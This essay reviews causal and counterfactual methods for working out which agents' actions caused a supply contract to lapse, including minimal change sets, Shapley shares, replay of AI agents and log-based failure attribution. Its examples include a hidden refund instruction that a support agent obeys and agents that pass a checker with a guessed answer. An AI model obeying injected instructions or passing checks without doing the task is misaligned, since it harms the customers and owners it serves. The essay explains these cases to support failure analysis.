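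Potochnik allows that when an outcome depends on many factors and a slight change in any of them would alter it, tracing the specific process may be the only possible explanation. The trace at least shows how small a change would have produced a different result. But the owner would usually do better to ask how likely each result was and what would have changed the odds. She can also ask why four milliseconds decided the result rather than, say, the suppliers' delivery records. That question has a stable answer, the first-come rule, and she can change the rule if she cares which supplier wins.

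The firm's owner should ask the same questions about near misses. If a payment arrives four milliseconds before the bank would have frozen the firm's account, the firm has much the same problem as if the payment had arrived four milliseconds too late. If she investigates only bad outcomes, she will miss the cases where the payment arrived just in time.

### When only a different rule would have changed it

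The firm that drops a supplier every quarter is at the other extreme. If one supplier had delivered on time in March and kept its place, the firm would have dropped another instead. Someone who tests the events one at a time will find that none of them made a difference to the number of suppliers left, and may conclude that the firm was bound to end up with one. No combination of scores would have left it with two. Ordinary overdetermination, which needs formal treatment, is different because changing several events together can alter the outcome.

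The owner should ask which rule would have had to differ, and what else would have changed with it. The rule could have dropped only suppliers below a minimum score, or stopped dropping them once three remained. The minimum-score rule is harder to assess because old scores are a poor guide to how many suppliers would have survived under it. Suppliers may have worked harder when one had to be dropped every quarter. The other rule would have left three suppliers whatever they scored. US regulators also turned to rules after the 2010 Flash Crash, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes.

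Philosophers disagree about how well causal models can handle changes of this kind. According to *Social structural explanation*, Steel calls an intervention "structure-altering" if it changes the causal relations among the other variables, and doubts that causal explanations can properly rely on one. Malinsky is more hopeful, and suggests treating structural features as parameters in a causal model and asking what would happen under other settings. This is probably easier for a purchasing firm, whose rules are often literally settings, than for capitalism or patriarchy, the cases Steel and Malinsky had in mind.

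Events still help explain the outcome. If the owner asks why the firm kept this supplier rather than one of the other seven, the scores are the right answer. In the lapsed contract, both events and rules made a difference. Lewis thought that no causal principle could single out one factor in such a case as "the" cause. Zheng, another philosopher discussed in the review, holds that we pick the factors we are willing and prepared to change. On Zheng's view, our willingness only affects which of the real causes we emphasize. An owner who can set the review calendar but can't control demand has a good reason to emphasize the calendar.

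### "If the firm had been more cautious"

Some "what if" clauses are too vague to assess, or don't make sense at all. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise this objection about social categories. Suppose an algorithm refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000. The claim that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000 is clear enough, but the claim that she would have got it if she had not been Latina is much less clear. We have to imagine a Nora who differs only in race, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that any defensible theory of race allows this. A biological theory might, but they reject it as scientifically outdated. Racial skeptics think there are no races to vary. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and they keep the concept to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh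 and Smart doubt that a model can vary race in this sense apart from that purpose.

They have a second argument, which applies beyond social categories. On a common view, we assess a counterfactual by looking at the imagined worlds most similar to ours, but similarity is vague. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world in which the button failed to work would be much more like ours than a world after a nuclear holocaust.

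Kusner and colleagues, whose proposed fairness test relies on such counterfactuals, suggested varying a particular aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race either. That reply seems too strong when someone can name exactly what to change. A lender could resubmit Nora's application with a different surname and see whether the algorithm approves it. This would give a definite result about the surname, though not about everything that being Latina involves.

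"Had the organization been more cautious, the contract would not have lapsed" is vague in a similar way. A forecasting agent that is cautious about shortages might report demand of 110 units, and one that is cautious about unsold stock might report 80. A more cautious compliance agent might keep its hold in place longer. Some kinds of caution would have helped the contract renew and others would have made the lapse more likely, so two people could agree on every fact about the firm and still disagree about whether the statement is true.

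To fix this, the clause should name a change someone could make, such as "had the scheduling agent kept the weekly reviews" or "had the software extended every contract that was still waiting for review." A good test is whether people who disagree about what caution is could still agree on whether the firm had made the change. Kasirzadeh and Smart want modelers to state their assumptions openly, including what a category means and what makes two imagined cases similar, but they don't recommend giving up counterfactuals either.

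This requirement is stricter than any in the theory of causation. As Ross notes, interventionists don't require that a cause be something people can change, so a storm can cause a late delivery. But an owner who hears that the goods would have arrived on time without the storm has learned little about what to do. She should also ask whether an extra week's stock would have kept the shelves full.

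## How do you work out what would have had to differ when many agents contributed?

Once each "what if" clause names a definite change, the owner can work out which changes would have saved her contract. The forecast, the compliance hold and the review calendar could each have been different. With only three factors, she can check every combination by hand. A firm with 30 such factors would have more than a billion combinations, so someone would have to decide which ones to try.

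### The contract as a set of equations

The owner can write out the contract as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, as in Miller's account of contrastive explanation. Social scientists have used such equations since the geneticist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, distinguish *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model, from *endogenous* variables, whose values come from the model's equations.

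The contract needs four endogenous variables, each of which is true or false:

- F: the forecast is below 100 units.
- H: there is a compliance hold.
- S: reviews are monthly, so none takes place before the expiry date.
- L: the contract lapses.

The sales data behind the forecast, and whatever else led the agents to act as they did, are exogenous. The equation for the outcome is:

L = (F or H) and S

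If either F or H is true, the contract goes to manual review, and if S is true, the review comes too late. All three were true, so the contract lapsed.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. We then leave the other equations unchanged and solve again. If the forecast had been 100, F would have been false, but "(false or true) and true" is still true, so the contract would have lapsed anyway.

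An intervention can change only the variables downstream of it. Suppose the compliance agent had placed a hold on every contract with a low forecast, so that H = F. A higher forecast would then also have removed the hold and saved the contract, but lifting the hold would not have raised the forecast. In fact the hold was routine, so F does not appear in the equation for H. An analyst who was wrong about whether the hold depended on the forecast would recommend the wrong repair to the owner.

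The answer also depends on the choice of variables. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, only endogenous variables can be causes, so an owner who treats the review calendar as a fixed background condition can't find that it caused the lapse. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model better describes the world. They point out that people regularly have such disputes, including in court.

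The purchasing firm is easy to model because somebody wrote its rules down. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that a causal model of a setting such as road traffic has to cover a great many influences, may grow too large to use, and may need frequent rebuilding as the situation changes. They instead rewind a simulation to a point before the action in question, run it forward many times, and see which features of the situation tend to accompany the action. This requires a good simulator, but nobody has to write out the causal structure by hand.

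### The minimal change sets

Three factors allow seven possible changes.

| What changes | Value of (F or H) and S | Result | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | (false or true) and true | Lapses | |
| H | (true or false) and true | Lapses | |
| S | (true or true) and false | Renews | Yes |
| F and H | (false or false) and true | Renews | Yes |
| F and S | (false or true) and false | Renews | No, S is enough |
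| H and S | (true or false) and false | Renews | No, S is enough |
| F, H and S | (false or false) and false | Renews | No |

A *minimal change set* is a set of changes that together would have produced the foil, but no smaller part of the set would have. The contract has two, {S} and {F, H}. It would still be in force if the firm had kept its weekly reviews, or if the forecast had been at least 100 and there had been no hold. {F, H} is minimal even though it has more members than {S}, because neither of its changes alone would have kept the contract in force.

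If the owner's foil is automatic renewal rather than renewal by hand, {F, H} is the only answer. If her foil is rejection by a reviewer, the model needs another variable, J, for the reviewer's willingness to approve the supplier, and the only minimal change set is {S, J}.

Suppose an engineer investigates by changing one factor at a time, resetting each before she tries the next. The contract still lapses when she raises the forecast and when she changes the hold, but it renews when she restores the weekly reviews. She will report that the calendar was the only difference-maker, which is true of single changes. But if weekly reviews cost too much, the owner may conclude that she could have done nothing else to prevent the lapse. If the engineer can't vary the calendar, she will find no difference-maker, and the lapse will look inevitable.

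You can check the sets by finding them a second way. F and S were enough for the lapse whether or not there was a hold, and H and S were enough whatever the forecast. To save the contract, a change has to break both combinations, {F, S} and {H, S}. Changing S breaks both. If S stays the same, both F and H have to change. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), building on earlier work by Raymond Reiter, gives the general result for programs that classify things, which is that the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal change sets determine each other in this way. So a factor in no minimal sufficient set is in no minimal change set either, and an investigator can drop it.

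### When either factor was enough

The forecast and the hold *overdetermine* the manual review, since either alone would have caused it. Lawyers and philosophers have long struggled with such cases, because under the usual "but for" test, a factor is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If either match alone would have burned down the whole forest, removing just one would not have saved it, so by this test neither match was a cause, which seems absurd.

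Their solution is to apply the test under a *contingency*, which means supposing that something else had been different. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first arsonist's match, so that match was a cause. By the same argument, the second match was also a cause. The low forecast was likewise a cause of the lapse, because the lapse would have depended on it if there had been no hold.

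If any contingency were allowed, too many things would count as causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw would count as a cause even though his rock never touched the intact bottle. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits, and they only allow contingencies that don't interfere with the process that actually led to the result. Only Suzy's throw then counts as a cause.

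Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a simpler rule that lets an investigator hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. In the rock-throwing case, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause. The forest case has no similar fact to hold fixed, so neither match is a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, and each is part of it. In the contract case, the causes are S and the combination of F and H, which are exactly the minimal change sets.

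But causes and change sets do not always match. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, but it would have shattered without her throw, so the minimal change set contains both throws. Suppose two of the firm's agents are instructed to cancel late orders, and one reaches an order a second before the other. The first agent's instruction caused the cancellation, but if the owner deletes only that instruction, the other agent will cancel the next late order. An owner who wants to know what would have had to differ needs the change set.

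When contributions add up, the answer can also depend on a threshold. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, the fish would have lived if either company had dumped nothing. If it takes 50, both companies would have had to stop. If it takes 80, only A's pollution made a difference, even though B dumped the same amount in all three cases. The contract's 100-unit threshold matters in the same way, since a forecast of 99 would have helped no more than one of 90.

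### Putting a number on each factor

Owners may prefer one number per factor to a list of sets. A popular choice is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. To calculate it, you start with none of the three factors present, add them in a random order, and note which one brings about the lapse.

| Order in which the factors arrive | Factor that brings about the lapse |
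|---|---|
| F, H, S | S |
| H, F, S | S |
| F, S, H | S |
| H, S, F | S |
| S, F, H | F |
| S, H, F | H |

S brings about the outcome in four of the six orders, and F and H in one each, so the shares are 2/3 for S and 1/6 each for F and H.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, restate the four requirements that these shares satisfy. The shares must add up to the total, a contributor that never adds anything must get zero, contributors that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and the shares for two combined results must be the sum of the shares for each. Only the Shapley value meets all four. Doron-Arad and Mossel also prove that these requirements rule out any credit for alternatives that were not used. If a programmer builds a feature on one library, the writers of another library that would have served equally well get nothing. A Shapley share therefore measures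 a contribution to the process that took place, although calculating it requires counterfactuals about what some of the contributors would have produced without the rest.

They also find that paying agents by Shapley shares, though fair after the event, can give agents a reason to choose badly beforehand. Suppose an agent can either do a job alone, producing something worth $10, or hand over a colleague's work worth $1,000. If the owner pays by Shapley shares, the agent earns $10 for doing the job alone and nothing for handing over the better work.

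In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead measure a factor's *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. The lapse already depended on S, so k is 0 and S's degree is 1. It would have depended on F only after one other change, the removal of the hold, so F's degree is 1/2. H's is also 1/2. The three degrees can add up to more than 1, in this case 2, because they are not shares of a whole.

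Elections show how degree of responsibility differs from Shapley share. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before a single supporter could change the result, so each supporter's degree falls to 1/6. Each supporter's Shapley share falls less, from 1/6 to 1/11. The unanimous election also has 462 minimal change sets, one for each group of six voters who could have switched, so a score is more compact than a list of those sets.

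But a score can leave out what the owner most needs to know. Suppose a second firm's contract lapses (L) if there is both a low forecast (F) and a hold (H), or if the review comes too late (S), so that L = (F and H) or S. As before, all three factors are true.

| | First firm: (F or H) and S | Second firm: (F and H) or S |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares of S, F, H | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
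| Degrees of responsibility of S, F, H | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Minimal change sets | {S}; {F, H} | {S, F}; {S, H} |

The Shapley shares are identical in the two firms, but the repairs that would have worked are different. Weekly reviews alone would have saved the first firm's contract, and so would correcting both the forecast and the hold. The second firm needed weekly reviews together with either a higher forecast or no hold. The degrees of responsibility differ between the firms, but in the second they don't show that every repair has to include S. An owner who sees only a ranking can't tell which changes are alternatives and which work only in combination, and she needs to know this before she spends money on a repair.

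Neither number measures moral fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition and define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A forecasting agent that had no idea its figure could contribute to a lapse would bear no blame for it, but its degree of responsibility would still be 1/2.

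### Following one action through the organization

Sometimes the owner already has an action in mind and wants to know how changing it would have changed the outcome. Part of that effect may come from how other agents would have responded to the change. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate this part from the rest in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*.

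Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides them. In one run the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 82%. The calculation compares three scenarios:

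1. In the run as it happened, the treatment failed, so the success rate is 0.
2. The treatment at step 10 stays the same, but from then on the clinician and the AI act as they would have acted after the override. The success rate is about 37.4%.
3. The treatment at step 10 changes as well. The success rate is 82%.

The step from 0 to 37.4% is the part of the effect that passes through later decisions, and it makes up 45.6% of the total. The remaining 44.6 percentage points, or 54.4%, pass through the patient's condition.

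The second figure measures what the new treatment adds when the clinician and the AI are already responding to it. If they had instead stuck to their original later actions, the new treatment might have added more or less. Triantafyllou and colleagues show in another experiment that the effect through agents alone and the effect through the environment alone need not add up to the total effect.

They then use Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among them. In the sepsis case, the AI's responses account for 26.5% of the whole effect and the clinician's own later decisions for 19.1%. They also ran an experiment in a small grid world, where a language model told two other agents what to collect and where to take it. When the experimenters made one of these agents pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but its share of the effect was zero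 because it could not act on the world directly. A coordinating agent that only gives orders, such as a manager in a firm, could also get a zero share, however much its orders mattered.

If the scheduling agent had kept the weekly reviews, the contract would have survived, but only because a reviewer would then have approved it. If the software had extended every contract that was waiting for review, the contract would have survived without any other agent having to act. The owner might prefer the software change for that reason.

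These percentages depend on strong assumptions. Several models can fit the same records equally well but imply different outcomes if something had been changed. To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the unobserved influences on different variables are independent and that randomness works in a particular orderly way. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

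### When the outcome was a matter of odds

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility for outcomes that the agents' actions only made more or less likely. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. They would still have crashed with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so Mu and Najib divide only the remaining 0.88.

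To do so, they ask how likely a crash is when some of the cars do what they actually did and the others do their best to prevent it:

- If neither car brakes, a crash is certain.
- If only the second car brakes, the chance is 0.6.
- If only the first car brakes, the chance is 0.2.
- If both brake, the chance is 0.12.

The first car's Shapley share is the average of what its failure to brake adds in the two possible orders, ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The first car gets more because its brakes would have been more likely to work. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would have been zero.

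The same method works when applied to the contract before anyone knows when it will expire. With ten days' wait and a review every 30 days, a contract that goes to review has a 2/3 chance of lapsing. Assuming the reviewer renews everything, the shares are 4/9 for the monthly calendar and 1/9 each for the forecast and the hold. The minimal change sets are unchanged, since making the changes in either set would have reduced the chance of a lapse to zero.

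Mu and Najib's assumption about the other agents suits a crash, which every driver is trying to avoid, better than it suits outcomes that no one decided. The firm's agents were not trying to prevent the lapse, because none of them had thought about it. So the shares describe what the agents could have done, but are little help in working out what would have happened if just one of them had acted differently and the rest had carried on as usual.

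### Recovering every minimal repair

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, engineers usually look for one step to blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Several steps may qualify, and the convention is to report the earliest. For the contract, this would mean reporting the scheduling agent's switch to monthly reviews and omitting {F, H}. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes Shapley values for steps that interact, but these have the same weakness as any other ranking.

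Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, set out to recover the whole list. Their algorithm takes the record of a failed run, including which messages depended on which, and has three stages:

1. It discards every event that could not have influenced the failure.
2. It lists the remaining single events as candidates, along with certain pairs. The two events in a pair must come from different agents, neither may influence the other, and their effects must meet at some later point.
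3. It replaces each single event with a correct version and re-runs what follows. If the task now succeeds, that event is a minimal repair, and the algorithm skips every pair containing it. Then it tests the pairs that are left.

For the contract, the algorithm would test F, H and S one at a time and find that S works. It would then skip {F, S} and {H, S}, test {F, H}, and find that this pair also works. Including an initial run to confirm the failure, this would take five runs, compared with seven to test all the singles and pairs.

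The savings were larger in Li and colleagues' experiments. They built 120 simulated workflows, each with four agents and 6 to 14 candidate events. Ninety of these had faults of a type the algorithm covers: a single fault, two faults that both needed repair, or two faults where repairing either was enough. The algorithm recovered the exact list of minimal repairs in all 90.

| Method | Exact lists where two repairs were both necessary | Exact lists overall | Average number of re-runs |
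|---|---|---|---|
| Every single and pair | 100% | 100% | 56.3 |
| Li and colleagues' algorithm | 100% | 100% | 25.3 |
| Single events only | 0% | 66.7% | 10.7 |
| Two events with the highest Shapley values | 100% | 33.3% | 3,285.3 |

Testing events one at a time never found a repair that needed two changes, for the same reason that the engineer missed {F, H}. The Shapley method always found a working repair, but it returned two changes even when one would have been enough, and it required by far the most computation.

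In the other 30 workflows, one of the two faulty events influenced the other. The algorithm does not consider such pairs, and it returned no repair for any of these workflows. This is a serious gap for organizations, where one agent's mistake often contributes to another's.

Li and colleagues also ran a pilot with 24 arithmetic tasks and a team of real language-model agents. One agent planned, two solved parts of the problem and one combined the results. The algorithm again recovered every list exactly, using 10 model calls on average where an exhaustive search needed 21. A language model that read the log of the failed run without re-running anything found none of the repairs that needed two changes. All the agents in the pilot ran on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so a current model might read the log better. Whether language-model agents can be re-run reliably enough for such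 tests is a separate problem.

The algorithm depends heavily on a complete record of who influenced whom. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of the dependency links, the share of lists it recovered exactly fell from 100% to 55.2%. In 73.3% of cases at least one true repair was still fully visible, so an owner would often have had a chance of finding something that worked, but she would not have known what was missing from the list. For example, if the purchasing firm's record failed to show that the compliance hold affected renewal, the algorithm would discard the hold at the first stage. It would still find {S} but miss {F, H}.

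The experiments were also easier than most real investigations. Li and colleagues planted the faults themselves, and no repair needed more than two changes. Searching for larger repairs quickly becomes more work, because 20 candidate events make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four.

They also gave the algorithm a correct version of every faulty message. No such version exists for the lapsed contract, because nobody made a mistake. The forecast of 90 was the best available estimate, and an agent that reported 100 to save the contract would have misled the firm. Before anyone can run the tests, the owner has to choose the alternatives, such as a lower threshold for automatic renewal, a hold that doesn't block renewal, or a review before every expiry date.

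## Can the answer be tested by re-running AI agents, or read from their logs?

The equations for the lapsed contract assume that each agent always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so with weekly reviews the reviewer always approves the supplier. AI agents are less predictable. Given the same sales data again, the forecasting agent might report 104 units, and a reviewer might ask for one more document and delay the contract until it was too late. So the owner can't be sure from the equations alone that weekly reviews would have prevented the lapse. But she can restore the agents to their earlier state and run them again with a different review schedule, which nobody can do with a human purchasing department.

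This takes some engineering. She could instead give the log to a language model and ask what went wrong, or ask the agents themselves. Both take much less work, and researchers have tested how often the answers are right.

### How a replay works

A *replay* re-runs a recorded process from a chosen point, with or without a change, to see what follows. For a team of AI agents, it goes roughly like this:

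1. While the firm is operating, software records every request that an agent sends to a language model or a tool, and every reply.
2. To investigate, an engineer restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded replies until they reach the chosen step.
3. She makes one change there, such as restoring the weekly reviews.
4. From that point on, the agents run live and get fresh replies.
5. She repeats this many times, does the same without the change, and compares how often the contract lapses.

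*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SymTrace that carries out the first four steps. SymTrace also stops the replay if a restarted agent sends a request that doesn't match the recorded one, because the agents would then no longer be retracing the original run.

The runs have to be repeated because the agents behave randomly. According to *Causal Agent Replay*, the output of commercially hosted models varies even at their least random setting, because of rounding and the way providers batch requests. A model on the firm's own machine, with a fixed random seed, can produce exactly the same output each time.

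In an invented example, the contract lapses in 70 of 100 unchanged reruns and in 20 of 100 reruns with weekly reviews. In the 30 unchanged runs that ended in renewal, the forecast happened to reach 100 and the compliance agent happened not to place a hold. In the 20 lapses under weekly reviews, the reviewer kept postponing. The owner can answer that weekly reviews would have cut the chance of a lapse by about 50 percentage points, give or take 12 for sampling error. With only ten runs of each kind, she might have seen seven lapses in the unchanged runs and two with weekly reviews. A gap that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the review schedule made no difference.

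Her question, though, was about one contract that did lapse, and a drop from 70% to 20% doesn't quite answer it. Suppose the frequencies are exact, so that of every 100 contracts, 70 lapse under monthly reviews and 20 lapse under weekly reviews. Weekly reviews save 50 of the 70 if all 20 are among them, and all 70 if none are. So the chance that weekly reviews would have saved this contract is between 71% and 100%. It is 71% if more frequent reviews never cause a lapse, which seems a safe assumption.

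In principle, an engineer could do better by giving both sets of runs the same random draws and checking for each lapse whether the change helps. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this for later work because the draws are hard to match up once the agents in the two runs are reading different text.

### Locating the last step that mattered

The owner may not know which change to test. *Causal Agent Replay* offers a way to search for the step that mattered. In the basic operation, the engineer goes back to a step, changes nothing, has the same model decide again, and runs the process forward from there. If the outcome often changes, the step looks important.

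Re-running one step of an agent's work is hard to interpret because the agent also repeats every later step. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose also that it would refuse half the time if it decided again. An engineer who re-runs the agent 100 times starting with the decision will see about 50 refunds. She will also see about 50 if she starts with the harmless lookup, because the agent then has to make the decision again. If she starts with the step that issues the refund, which only carries out the decision, she will see 100.

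The remedy is a *point-of-commitment* rule, which picks the latest step where redrawing the step still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the example, this is the decision to refund. The lookup comes earlier, and by the time the agent issues the refund, the outcome can no longer change.

The rule works less well for the lapsed contract. The scheduling agent set the calendar before the forecast came in, and the hold came last. If the engineer redraws the hold, the low forecast still sends the contract to a review that comes too late. If she redraws the forecast, the compliance agent also decides again, and in some runs both obstacles disappear. The rule therefore picks the forecast, and the owner may overlook the hold. To find the pair, the engineer would need to search for every minimal repair, using a method like the one Li and colleagues developed.

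*Causal Agent Replay* validates the method only on synthetic causal models built with a known right answer. In one, the middle of three steps was decisive, and the method found it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the method gave them nearly equal credit (0.44 and 0.45) and a third step almost none. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how well the method works on a team of language models.

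The demonstrations also use mock tools. A purchasing firm would need them too, because otherwise 200 replays could place 200 real orders. Someone would have to build a stand-in for the supplier, and the result would depend partly on how well it imitated the supplier's responses. Replays can also fail when they only read external data. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but rejected the same request during the replay, apparently because it had received too many.

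### A rerun can succeed by luck

Many methods for repairing agent teams have the agents try the task again, perhaps with criticism of the first attempt, and count a success as a repair. Luan and colleagues tested whether this is justified. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems, which failed in 536 of the 600 runs. Annotators then marked where each failed run went wrong.

Rerunning the agents from scratch reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts. SymTrace, which replayed the record up to the marked step and ran everything afterwards live, reproduced it in 80.78%. The replayed steps matched the original perfectly, but in 71% of cases there were only two or three of them. When there were at least nine, SymTrace's advantage over a full rerun grew to about 26 percentage points. That is encouraging for firms, whose processes tend to be long.

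Luan and colleagues then compared several ways of repairing the failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from scratch | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay, intervening at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay, intervening at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
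| Replay, intervening at a step with visible symptoms | 1 | 20.15% |

The reflection and the criticism did not help. A single targeted intervention repaired almost three times as many failures as three fresh starts, but still left four in five unrepaired. The intervention combined a better choice of step with specific advice about the problem, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

A success on a rerun is weak evidence that a change fixed the problem, because the agents may just have been lucky. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times with the same settings. More than half of the repeats failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A failed run can likewise succeed when repeated without any fix.

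The agents can also reach the right answer without fixing the original problem. One task was to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages the agents retrieved did not contain the weather records. When the agents started over, they still lacked the records, but they used general knowledge of Chicago's climate to give an answer of 30%, which the automatic checker accepted. An engineer who looked only at the score would think the retrieval problem was fixed.

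Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for luck with a placebo, as medical trials do. A second model reads the log of a failed run, chooses a step, and proposes a single replacement action. They restore the state before that step, make the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, they put the agent's own action back in at the same step and again let the agent continue five times. They credit the proposed repair only with the difference in outcomes between the two sets of runs.

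The placebo matters a good deal because a failed run can succeed when it is rerun with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis deliberately chose failures that the agent tended to repeat, but when they picked steps at random and put the original action back, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded. One proposed repair did harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a customer's refund, and all five continuations failed, whereas three of the five placebo runs succeeded. The owner's unchanged reruns are also a placebo. In the invented figures, 80 of 100 runs with weekly reviews ended in renewal, but so did 30 of the 100 unchanged runs.

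A placebo does not address the Chicago problem, so someone has to check how the successful runs succeeded. The owner would want to know, for example, if weekly reviews work only because the reviewer approves everything without reading it.

### Did the agents start from the same place?

All of this assumes that the engineer has restored the earlier state correctly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history. Under this standard, anyone making such a claim should restart the same agent from the same state, with only that part of the history altered. They should also report a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored copies behave like a reference run when nothing is altered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several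 methods that restart the agent this way, but none that reports a replay certificate. *Causal Agent Replay* comes closest, since it proposes to measure how well replays match, but it gives no figure.

Their experiment shows why the measurement is worth making. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so that no language model could add randomness. The saved copies matched the originals on the usual check, a digital fingerprint of the data, but the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

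The saved copies disagreed with the live run because they did not include its position in the fixed sequence from which a computer usually takes its random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position as well, all 24 agreed with the live run. Before that, the five copies of each state had agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

This fault might not matter to the owner. To compare 70 lapses with 20, she needs the reruns to have the same odds as the original, but they don't have to repeat it draw for draw. Exact repetition matters if she wants to claim that this one run would have gone differently. In the experiment, the final result never changed, because the script retried any tool that failed. Nobody has yet measured whether such divergences change what a language model does.

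Missing data is a more serious problem for her. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the recorded settings, 42 of the 71 replays matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of this gap was harmless, because the printed text often included the expiry time of a login. When they ignored the printed text, the numbers were 66 and 70.

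In the four remaining cases, however, the printed output and test results matched, but the contents of a phone app's database differed. In another case, two reconstructions passed every check. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out and tried to edit a playlist with an earlier login. The app allowed the edit in one reconstruction and refused it in the other.

That last case is a particular problem for counterfactuals, because a replay with a change leads the agents to take new steps, which may depend on data that the original run never used. Suppose the purchasing firm's reviewer needs a password to approve a contract. No review took place before the contract lapsed, so the log won't show whether the password worked. Even if an unchanged replay matched the record perfectly, the owner couldn't learn from it whether a weekly review could have gone ahead.

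### Reading the log

A language model can read a log in minutes, without restoring any state. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the first large test of this approach in 2025. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The model had to name the responsible agent and the step where the earliest decisive error occurred. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best result for finding the step was about 14%.

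Models have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same test to five newer models from the GPT-5.6, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet families. The models found the right step in 43–52% of the shorter logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25–39% of the longer ones, which average 29. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 50.0% over all the logs by first filtering for the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with their neighbors. Even the longer logs are short compared with a purchasing firm's, which could easily run to thousands of steps in a single month.

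The owner can help by keeping better records. The Who&When logs record each agent's output but not its input. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete logs, and its best log-reading method found the right step in 30.3% of them. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, this fell to 17%. With the complete logs, re-running the system as well to check suspected steps raised the figure only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

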